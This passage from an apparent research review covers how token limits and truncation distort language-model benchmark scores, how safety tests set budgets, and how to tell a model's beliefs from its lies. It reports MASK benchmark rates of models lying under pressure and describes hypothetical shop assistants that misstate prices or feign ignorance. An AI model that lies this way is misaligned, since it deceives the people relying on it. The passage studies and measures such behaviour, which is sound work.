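| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

Doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens raised the score by 40 points. Removing the limit entirely could have added at most 3 more points, for a score of about 95%. The score at 1,024 tokens falls between the 512-token score and that maximum.

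In the row for 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the runs finished, but the model got 51.55% of the problems right. So more than a tenth of all runs hit the limit and still contained a number that the marking program accepted. The model may have reached the answer and gone on writing, or the program may have picked the right number out of unfinished working.

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports the same pattern on the same problems with a limit of 512 tokens. Runs that ended naturally were right 99.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% for runs that hit the limit. The second figure would be lower if the marking had not recovered some answers from incomplete text. At 128 tokens, almost none of the runs that hit the limit contained an answer.

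In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) gave four Gemma 4 models a limit of 256 tokens for each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 65% of responses hit the limit. The marking program still found an answer letter in all but 5% to 12% of them, depending on the model, so most of the cut-off responses had already named an option.

But a letter in an unfinished response may not be the model's final choice. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, asked the model GLM-5.2 to think step by step and pick which of ten maths problems needed the same method as a given one. In 63.3% of 2,000 responses, it ran out of tokens partway through its reasoning, but the program that extracted its choices still recorded one. Rashid and Kellis noticed this only when they checked why each response had stopped, and threw out all 2,000.

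A tester should record whether each run hit the limit and whether it gave a final answer. Only runs that hit the limit without answering count toward q in the formula. The tester should also check the marking program, because its rules can affect the score as much as the limit does. When Verma marked the same responses with three programs, the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

### Unfinished questions are usually harder

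Leaving out truncated runs is unfair because models tend to hit the limit on hard questions, rather than on a random sample of them all.

Rashid and Kellis gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 210 competition maths problems, with up to 32,768 tokens for each. It finished 146 and got 144 of those right, or 98.6%. It also got two right in runs it didn't finish, which made its score on the whole set 69.5%. If it had finished every run, that score could have been anywhere from 69.5% to 99%. Raising the limit had already cut the share of truncated runs from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, but Rashid and Kellis didn't raise it further. They suspect that truncation depends at least as much on the difficulty of the problem as on the limit.

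Their results can't show how many of the remaining 64 problems the model would have solved. If the reader doesn't know about the limit, "solves 70% of competition problems" and "solves nearly every competition problem" are both fair descriptions of the same runs, so neither headline figure reveals much about the model's ability.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) could measure difficulty more directly because its tasks came in three sizes. In each task, a model had to choose an apartment for a group, schedule a meeting or solve a similar problem involving four, six or eight people or items. The model had to decide whether to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a requirement. GPT-OSS-120B attempted 8,640 tasks, and 185 responses remained truncated after retries with larger limits. Of these, one was at size four, 35 were at size six and 149 were at size eight.

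Li and colleagues count truncated responses in the total as failed deliveries but don't call them reasoning errors, since nobody saw the model reason its way to a wrong answer. They report that the model chose correctly in 83.46% of all tasks and 85.29% of those it finished, and that it would have reached 85.60% if every missing answer had been right.

The gap is only about 2 points overall, but it affects what the results imply about larger tasks. On the half of the tasks that Li and colleagues used to compare models, GPT-OSS scored 85.5% at size six and 80.8% at size eight. Without the truncated responses, the scores are 86.4% and 85.4%, so most of the decline disappears. The larger tasks may have been harder to get right, or may only have needed more tokens than the model had.

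Leaving out truncated runs can even produce a higher score than the model could have achieved by finishing every run. Li and colleagues grouped their tasks in sixes and counted how often the model got all six right. It did so in 502 of 1,440 groups, or 34.9%. Dropping the 144 groups with a truncated response raises the figure to 38.7%. But 120 of those groups already contained a wrong answer, so the model had failed them whatever the missing answers were. If every missing answer had been right, the model would have got all six right in only 526 groups, or 36.5%.

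A rule that ignores truncated runs also rewards a model for running out of tokens instead of giving a wrong answer. In the example with 100 questions, suppose the model had kept thinking on the ten it got wrong until it ran out of tokens on those too. It would have solved no more problems, but its score on finished questions would have risen from 87.5% to 100%.

Truncation can also distort comparisons between two versions of a test. In a pilot study, Rashid and Kellis gave a model maths problems with and without extra material to read. The model hit its limit in 50–53% of runs with the extra material and 38.6% of runs without it. They discarded the pilot because they couldn't separate any effect of the material on the model's ability from its effect on the length of the answers.

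### Unreached questions in school tests

School testing has a precedent for this problem. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, has a time limit, and some students never reach the last questions. If a student skips a question and answers later ones, PISA counts the skipped question as wrong because the student had a chance to answer it. It treats questions the student never reached differently.

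Until 2012, PISA handled unreached questions inconsistently. Its statisticians ignored them when estimating how hard each question was, but counted them as wrong when estimating how able each student was. From 2015, they treated unreached questions in both calculations as if the student had never received them.

The OECD wanted to make the two calculations agree and to remove an advantage for guessing. If a student has a minute left for ten multiple-choice questions with four options each, and blanks count as wrong, she can expect to gain two or three marks by ticking boxes at random and none by honestly leaving the questions blank. Under the newer rule, blanks don't count against her.

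PISA can leave questions out more safely than an ordinary exam can. According to the OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017), different groups of students answer different subsets of the questions. The scoring therefore already has to compare students who answered different questions, and it adjusts for how hard each question was, which a plain percentage of finished questions does not do.

A PISA student also has one time limit for many questions, so the questions she doesn't reach are at the end of the booklet. Most tests of language models set a separate limit for each question, so the model fails to finish the questions that take it longest. PISA's newer rule would suit an AI agent that works through a list of tasks in a fixed order with one budget for the whole list. It suits most language model tests poorly because the questions that hit the limit are the hard ones.

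Even for PISA, the newer rule isn't neutral, because slow students may be weaker on average and a student who knew the rule could spend all her time on the early questions. Some tests are also meant partly to measure speed, and for those it makes sense to count unreached questions as wrong. A typing test, for example, couldn't measure speed if it ignored the words a person had no time to type.

### Forced answers can mislead

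Forcing a model to answer when it hits its limit gives the test an answer to score, but it changes what the test measures. The models that Wang and colleagues tested did much better with unfinished thinking than with none.

Truncated reasoning can also be worse than none. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested four leading models on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and cut their reasoning to between 10% and 70% of its usual length. A Gemini model scored 67% with no reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning, so a tester who used the 17% to estimate its ability would have greatly underestimated it. A Grok model still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual reasoning tokens.

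One possible reason is that a model with a partial solution tends to continue from it, and the last number it wrote may be an intermediate result. A model with no reasoning has to answer directly. Whatever the explanation, a tester who forces answers should also measure how the model does without thinking, and report forced answers separately from those the model gave on its own.

Some researchers turn thinking off instead. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models who invented the radio, the telephone and other disputed inventions. Two often used up their output limit on thinking before answering. The researchers switched off thinking for those two and asked again, and almost all the answers were then complete. This is reasonable for a study of what people see when they ask a chatbot a question, but it would work poorly for a mathematics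 test because it would measure the two models without the thinking they rely on.

### When more tokens don't settle it

A rerun gives better evidence than a forced answer because the model gets to finish. But some runs never seem to finish. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reports that one model hit a 600-token limit on 58% of a small sample of 50 maths problems. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it still hit the limit on 22% of them. It solved 22 problems in under 750 tokens, but 11 runs went past 4,000, and we can't tell where they would have ended. For a model like this, a moderately larger limit lets the runs that were nearly done finish but leaves the others as uncertain as before.

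The way a tester reruns questions can also bias the result. Suppose that half the time a model takes a quick but wrong route on a problem, and the other half it takes a longer route that reaches the right answer but exceeds the limit. If the tester keeps retrying at the same limit until a run finishes, she will always record a wrong answer, even though the model would be right half the time with a larger limit. She can avoid this by saving the unfinished text and letting the model continue from it, or by rerunning every question with the larger limit.

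Li and colleagues took an intermediate approach. They used limits of 2,048, 3,072 and 6,144 tokens, kept the responses that had finished and retried others in stages. They never selected answers for being correct, a practice that would have inflated the score. But they acknowledge that their results measure the model's performance under this staged procedure, not at any one limit.

A higher token limit doesn't always change a test's conclusion. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used a test to select a set of problems by difficulty. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of truncated responses from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the sets selected at the two limits had an overlap of 0.90, where 1 means identical. Two runs at the same limit had an overlap of 0.88, so raising the limit changed the set no more than repeating the test did. A researcher who wants a rough list of hard problems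 may not need to rerun the test at a higher limit.

### How much truncation is too much?

Researchers have started to set thresholds for truncation but don't agree on one. Garg and Sagtani advise choosing limits that keep truncation below 5%. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on questions about rooms that the models had to explore through photographs. They counted truncated responses as unanswered and excluded a result from their ranking if more than 15% of its responses were truncated or exceeded the amount of text the model could read.

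Liu and colleagues' results show why a rule like this is needed. In one of the excluded settings, the model Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.4%, below the 26.2% expected from random guessing. It scored 37.9% when it saw no photographs. Adding the photographs is very unlikely to have removed the ability it showed without them, so missing answers probably caused a large part of the drop.

The choice of threshold matters for current models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gave eight models a limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, each model hit the limit in fewer than 1% of runs. On the harder AIME problems, the four models trained to reason hit it in 6.8% to 11.4% of runs, so all four would pass a 15% threshold and fail a 5% one. Averaging over both sets would have hidden the difference, and the paper recommends naming the test alongside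 any truncation rate.

The acceptable amount of truncation depends on what the tester wants to conclude, so a fixed threshold is only a rough guide. Suppose two models score 70% and 74% when truncated runs count as wrong. If each has 3% of its runs truncated, their possible scores are 70–73% and 74–77%, so the second model is ahead whatever the missing answers would have been. If each has 5% truncated, the ranges are 70–75% and 74–79%, and the order could change. A tester who only wants to know whether a model scores above 50% could accept far more truncation.

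Excluding results makes a model that thinks for a long time more likely to disappear from a ranking, even if it would do well with a higher limit. Printing the result with its range and leaving the model unranked is more informative.

Verma suggests choosing the limit on a separate sample of questions before the main test. The tester raises it until almost no runs hit it and further increases raise the score by no more than a small amount chosen in advance. Both conditions matter. As the limit rose from 16 to 128 tokens, Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 1.36% to 4.85%. A tester who looked only at the scores could have concluded that the model was levelling off at around 5%. But at least 99% of runs hit the limit throughout that range, which shows that the model had barely begun to answer.

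Verma also recommends that testers publish the limit, the typical and longest response lengths, the share of runs that hit the limit and the conditions that make a run stop. For models that think, Verma recommends counting thinking and answer tokens separately where possible. When Verma turned thinking on and set a total limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used them all for thinking and had none left for an answer. With thinking off, that limit had been enough for many complete solutions.

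### Which budget suits which claim?

A tester can measure success at any budget, but a score supports a claim about how a model will perform in use only if the test budget matches the one people will have. A company testing whether its product works should therefore use the settings its customers will get. If customers get 2,000 tokens and the model needs 3,000, they get no answer, and the model's partial progress doesn't help them.

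In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) follow this reasoning in a test of reading contracts. Each model had to label 17 statements about a contract, for example as supported or contradicted by it. Two Qwen models each had a limit of 32,768 tokens, which covered both thinking and labels. When a model reached its limit before giving the labels, they counted this as a failure of the configuration, meaning the model together with its settings. That result is accurate for anyone who plans to use the same configuration, but it doesn't show what the model could do with different settings.

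To support a claim that a model is safe, a tester has to consider the people most likely to misuse it. A criminal group or a government can pay for longer runs than an ordinary customer can, and it can try many times. Suppose a model completes some harmful task in 3% of runs, at $300 a run. It would be nearly worthless as a product, but if the attempts are independent, a group that makes 100 of them has a 95% chance of at least one success, for $30,000. The 97% failure rate offers little protection if the group can tell when an attempt has worked.

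The two claims also use opposite ends of the range. In the example with 100 questions, a company that promises customers a level of performance should rely on 70%. A safety team that wants to rule out an ability should start from 90%, because the missing answers might all be successes. If 90% would be dangerous and 70% would not, the team has to rerun the questions with more compute, or treat the model as dangerous until it has done so.

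A small budget can hide a dangerous ability, as it would have in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. A safety team can report the largest budget it used and whether the score was still rising at that budget. It should also allow for falling prices, because if the price of a token halves, the same $30,000 buys twice as many attempts, and a test that matched a misuser's budget last year no longer does.

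Developers and regulators have accepted the general principle. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework aims for tests that come close to what a capable adversary could get out of the model, including at its highest settings. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to match the effort that realistic misusers could make, and to give their testers enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Neither document sets a number of tokens or dollars. That leaves room to adapt as models change, but two developers with very different budgets can both claim to follow the principle.

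### A fixed price for open problems

For some questions, no budget is clearly large enough. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) introduced a test of 68 Erdős problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each system gets $300 per problem and no human help.

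Epoch AI ran five systems at this budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. A full run costs at most $20,400 per system, or $102,000 for all five.

The result here should include the budget, as Epoch AI's does: GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems for $300 each, in one attempt per problem. Reporting bounds would be pointless, because counting every unsolved problem as a possible success would give a range of 3% to 100%. Leaving out the unsolved problems would be worse, because a system that submits only proofs that pass the check would score 100% as soon as it solved one.

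That figure doesn't show what the same model could do with $3,000 a problem or a mathematician guiding it. A quarter of the problems had been solved by late October, according to Epoch AI (2026), but by different people and systems with different resources. Those solutions are evidence that the problems were solvable, but only weak evidence of what any particular model would have achieved with more money.

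The fixed price does make comparisons easier. If a later model solves ten problems at $300 each, it has become better at finding proofs for that price, and the gain can't be due to the tester spending more. Part of the gain could still come from cheaper tokens, because the same $300 would then buy more thinking. A dollar limit measures what a user can get for the money, while a token limit comes closer to measuring how well the model uses its thinking. Tokens are not fully comparable either, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one.

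### Is efficiency part of the ability?

Although a limit can hide an ability, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, considers efficiency part of intelligence. It therefore publishes each system's cost per task alongside its score. In December 2024, it reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on the first version of the test within a cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize sees the higher score as a different and in some ways less impressive achievement, because part of it came from extra search.

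A good argument for this view is that a test with no limit would give full marks to both a good mathematician and a program that tries every possible proof until it finds one that works. Nobody would call that program a great mathematician, because a good mathematician is distinguished by how few possibilities she has to try.

But efficiency matters less for some purposes. A patient with a rare disease doesn't care whether the model that found a treatment used a thousand tokens or a billion. A company whose network has been broken into gains nothing from learning that the attack was inefficient. In such cases, the amount of compute matters only if it is large enough to stop someone from trying.

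A curve of score against budget serves both purposes, because readers can judge efficiency by how early it rises and danger by how high it goes. If two models' curves cross, as they would in the opening example, the choice of a single limit decides which model appears better.

A low score at a tight limit is evidence of inefficiency only if the limit was sensible for the task. Losing on time in a five-minute chess game is evidence about a player's speed because both players agreed to the clock. Garg and Sagtani's limit cut off 65% of the answers to a general-knowledge test, which was not a test of speed. A tester who wants to measure speed has to choose the limit for that purpose and tell the model about it, so that the model can decide how to use its tokens.

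## What does a model believe when its quick and slow answers differ?

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The psychologist Shane Frederick made the problem famous in 2005 as part of a short test of whether people check the first answer that comes to mind.

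Suppose a language model says "10 cents" when it has to answer at once and "5 cents" after 100 tokens of thinking. (A tester would have to change the story and the prices, because models have probably read the original often enough to recall the answer.) Unlike Jean and Kate, who struggled to produce one answer, this model produces two that can't both be true. To test whether the model is honest, a tester has to decide which answer it believes.

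### Three views of the model's belief

Perhaps the model believes whatever guides its actions now. If it runs a shop's till and can't reason before acting, it will charge 10 cents for the ball. We would predict this correctly if we assumed it believes the ball costs 10 cents, but not if we assumed it believes 5 cents.

One problem with this view is that a model forced to answer will always output something. Asked for a twenty-digit product in a single pass, it may write different digits on different tries, and those are hardly beliefs. A defender of the view can rule them out by requiring the answer to stay the same across samples and wordings. But "10 cents" as an answer to the bat-and-ball problem might pass that test, even though the model would drop it after checking one sum. A person who blurts out "10 cents" and corrects herself a second later would probably say she spoke too soon,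 not that she used to believe it.

This suggests a second view, that the model believes the answer it would reach after more thinking. The view is appealing because corrections usually go in one direction. Someone who has worked out that the answer is 5 cents doesn't go back to 10, and she can see that her first answer was wrong by standards she already accepted. But the same reasoning implies that a model believes a twenty-digit product before it has multiplied anything, when at most it has a disposition to form that belief. More thinking also doesn't always improve the answer. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned its way to the wrong year for a computer scientist's honour, its first doubts were more accurate than its conclusion. So this view has to specify how much thinking to allow, and that choice can determine which answer counts as the model's belief.

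On a third view, the model can have both beliefs. In the 1980s, Robert Stalnaker proposed that a person may have several separate sets of beliefs, or fragments, each consistent in itself and each guiding her in different situations. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea by asking what information a person has available for each task. Someone who can easily spell "dreamt" may be stuck when asked for an English word that ends in "mt", because she has the information available for spelling the word but not for finding it by its last letters.

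On this view, the model has "10 cents" available for immediate replies and "5 cents" for replies after thinking, and neither is its single real belief. The view also fits the models that Davidson and colleagues retrained, which gave one answer to a question but accepted two.

The hardest problem for Stalnaker's version is that each fragment contains everything that follows from it. The total price and the difference between the prices imply that the ball costs 5 cents, so any fragment with both facts already contains the right answer. Stalnaker could reply that the quick answer uses a fragment with one fact missing, as if the model had read that the bat costs $1.00. That is plausible for the bat and ball, but not for the twenty-digit product, which follows from the two numbers alone. Elga and Rayo avoid the problem by requiring only obvious consequences to be available at each step, and more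 become available as the person's attention moves. But then no fragment has to contain "5 cents" until the model has done some thinking.

The view also makes it too easy to invent a new fragment for every answer, so it is useful only if it predicts what the model will do in some other task. For example, a tester could show the model "the ball costs 10 cents" and ask whether this is correct, again without letting it think first. If the model rejects the answer it has just given, it had information available for checking that it didn't use for answering. If it accepts the answer, it probably still had to compute "5 cents".

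### When does the answer first appear?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a run where a model settles on its final answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and on a corrected version of MMLU, an easier multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At many points in each run, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They used a probe to read the model's internal states up to that point, they made the model answer immediately, and they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the written reasoning and judge which option, if any, it favoured.

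On the MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers usually predicted the final answer correctly from the start of the thinking, while Gemini caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose over the run. A difference near zero means the written thinking reveals the answer about as fast as the internal states do. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between the two benchmarks.

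One easy question asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such thinking "performative", because it reads like an attempt to find the answer when the model is already confident of it.

Part of the gap probably comes from Gemini's instructions, which told it to name an option only if the text clearly leaned towards one, and so delayed its answers. The probe might also have worked out some answers itself. Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28%, about chance, compared with 88% for the real probe. Like other control tasks, this rules out the probe memorizing answers but not computing them. The forced answers are better evidence because they come from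 the model itself. Early in R1's MMLU runs, when the probe and the forced answer disagreed, the forced answer was right more often.

For many easy questions, then, the model already has an answer when its run is truncated and only fails to report it. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's choice, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, they kept 97% with half the tokens by stopping at 80% confidence.

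For hard questions, the model often hasn't computed the answer yet. At the start of R1's runs on GPQA-Diamond, both the probe and the forced answer were wrong about the final choice 40% of the time. Two independent random guesses among four options would both be wrong 56% of the time, so the model had some early information, but not much. Difficulty also depends on the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 started near chance on MMLU, and the probe's accuracy rose sharply only in the second half of the model's thinking.

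The bat-and-ball problem belongs to neither group, because the model holds an answer early and then replaces it. R1 did something similar with a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3. It leaned towards an option that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that option rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text. A tester who stopped the run at step 37 would have recorded a confident belief that R1 was about to abandon.

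Such reversals don't seem to be typical on easy questions. In 215 of 522 MMLU runs, the probe gave R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. All three views lead to the same conclusion about what the model believed in those runs, because its quick and slow answers were the same. The written thinking also changed course less than half as often in those runs as in the others, which suggests that R1 is often really uncertain when it writes that it is reconsidering.

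### Can a model tell when more thinking would help?

If a model could detect when its quick answer was unreliable, it could use extra tokens only on the questions that need them. Most research has addressed the narrower question of whether a model's internal states, before it writes anything, predict that it will answer correctly.

A model's internal states before it answers a factual question predict, to some extent, whether it will answer correctly. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) recorded the internal states of six open models just after they had processed a trivia question. The researchers used the difference between the average state before right answers and the average state before wrong ones to score how likely a model was to answer new questions correctly. The scores also worked for other kinds of fact, such as birth years and the countries of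 cities, where they predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. They correlated with unprompted answers of "I don't know" too. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the predictions were close to chance. The signal seems to reflect whether a model can recall a fact and to be little help in predicting whether it can derive an answer.

In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report much better predictions for mathematics. They trained simple classifiers on four thinking models' internal states at the last token of each question. On a mix of maths tests, the classifiers predicted whether a model would eventually solve a problem with 96.7% to 98.9% accuracy. However, a classifier can do well on such a mix by recognizing which problems come from a hard test. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested classifiers within GSM8K alone, accuracy fell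 to between 70.1% and 89.0%, where guessing would give 50%. They acknowledge that the signal may partly reflect how hard the question is.

Their classifiers also captured some information about how much thinking a problem needs. Among problems the models solved, those near the classifier's dividing line took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those far from it.

Chen and Varoquaux (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested another method, which needs no training. They asked three models whether they could answer a question accurately and, without letting them generate anything, combined the probability of "Yes" across layers and token positions. The combined score predicted whether the models would succeed with average AUCs of 56.9, 62.4 and 65.6, where 50 is chance. On GSM8K, the probability each model assigned to the question's wording was a better predictor for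 all three. A person's feeling of knowing can be similarly unreliable when it comes from familiarity with the topic.

Even a perfect prediction that a model will fail at low effort wouldn't show that more thinking would help, because the model might still fail. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems at three levels of reasoning effort. Its accuracy rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest. If high effort spoiled none of the model's right answers, it fixed 5.4 of the 13.4 low-effort failures per 100 problems, so more thinking would help with only about 40% of the failures that a perfect predictor identified.

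Success was also harder to predict when the model thought more. The AUC of a simple probe fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, although a more complex probe reached 0.76. This makes sense if the outcome depends partly on what happens during the thinking, which a probe applied beforehand can't measure.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that models' internal states contained better information about how hard students find a problem (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than about how often the model solves it (0.40 to 0.64). GPT-OSS also produced longer reasoning for problems that people find hard, even when it could reliably solve them. It may therefore be using extra tokens on problems that look hard rather than on those where it needs them.

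None of these studies trained a probe to predict whether more thinking would help. Researchers could do this by running every question at a small and a large thinking budget, then training the probe on whether the larger budget turned a wrong answer into a right one. A successful probe would show that the model's internal states contained this information. Researchers would need another experiment to show that the model could use it to decide when to think.

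### Calling something a lie

Testing whether a model is honest requires knowing what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, intending someone else to accept it as true. A model that states a false belief is therefore inaccurate but not lying. The paper takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to deceive.

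Each of the 1,500 examples in MASK concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact by giving it a goal that conflicts with telling the truth. In most examples, the testers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and they add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the neutral answers conflict or show that the model lacks the information, the testers record "no belief". Otherwise, a program compares the model's belief with the statement made under pressure and counts a lie if the two differ, though evasive answers don't count as lies.

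Among models from early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. GPT-4o's beliefs were correct 78.6% of the time, so ignorance wasn't the main problem. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements, its admissions and denials of lying matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

MASK's scores already depend on one kind of budget, the number of attempts. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, the share of examples where GPT-4o lied at least once rose to 63.0%. A model that doesn't know the answer can also look honest on the main score, because it has no belief to contradict. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the lowest rate of lying, 13.1%, but its beliefs were correct only 23.0% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore also report results without the "no belief" cases.

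The amount of thinking could matter just as much. Suppose the model with two answers serves customers for a shop that would like to charge 10 cents for the ball. If a tester gives it different thinking budgets for the neutral question and for the customer's question, MASK's rule can go wrong in at least three ways:

| Neutral question | Customer's question | MASK's verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
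| Long budget: "5 cents" | Short budget: "10 cents" | Lie | The model made a quick mistake |
| Short budget: "10 cents" | Long budget: "5 cents" | Lie | The model worked out the truth and told it |
| Short budget: "10 cents" | Long budget: works out 5 cents, says "10 cents" | Honest | The model lied |

Using the same token limit for both questions would help but might not be enough, because a model under pressure may use many of its tokens considering what its employer wants, which leaves fewer for the arithmetic. A better comparison would add a third prompt with the same shop, length and limit, but no reason to overcharge. If the model still says "10 cents", it is probably making a mistake. If it says "5 cents" to this prompt and "10 cents" only under pressure, the case for a lie is much stronger. Ren and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at its "low" reasoning setting, so their results describe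 what the model believes and says at that setting, and might not hold at a higher one.

Whether a statement is a lie depends on the information the model had available when it made the statement. This is close to Elga and Rayo's view, with the compute budget as part of the task. The answer the model would have reached with more thinking matters for a different criticism. If it had plenty of room to check the price and didn't, it was careless, but it wasn't lying.

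### When "I don't know" stops being true

Suppose someone asks a model for the prime factors of 8,633, which are 89 and 97. The model can find them by dividing by each prime in turn. Since 89 is the 24th prime, this takes 24 divisions, or about 720 tokens at 30 tokens per division. With a limit of 100 tokens, the model can try only 2, 3 and 5. If it then says it doesn't know the answer, that is true.

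With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the model might still stop after three divisions and say "I don't know". That would be literally true, because it hasn't found the factors, but misleading, because most people would assume it had made a reasonable attempt or couldn't find the answer. A more honest reply would be "I haven't worked it out, but I probably could."

If the model finds the factors 89 and 97 in its thinking but says "I don't know" so that the person will believe it doesn't, it is lying about its own knowledge. MASK would record this as an evasion, because the reply doesn't state any factors that could contradict the model's belief. If the model instead makes a mistake dividing by 89, the last prime it needs to try, it may say that 8,633 is prime. That would be an error rather than a lie, even if the model sounded confident.

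A model may also say "I don't know" because someone else decided it should. When the classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained predicts failure, their system makes the model begin its reply by saying that the question is "beyond my capability boundary", then give a short outline of an approach. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this cut QwQ-32B's average token use on the questions it had got wrong from 4,096 to 262, without lowering its overall accuracy of 71.5%. But the wording is too strong, because the classifier predicts only that the model will fail under the test conditions, and the model might succeed with more tokens or a second attempt. It would be more accurate for the reply to say that the model probably can't solve the problem within its current limit.
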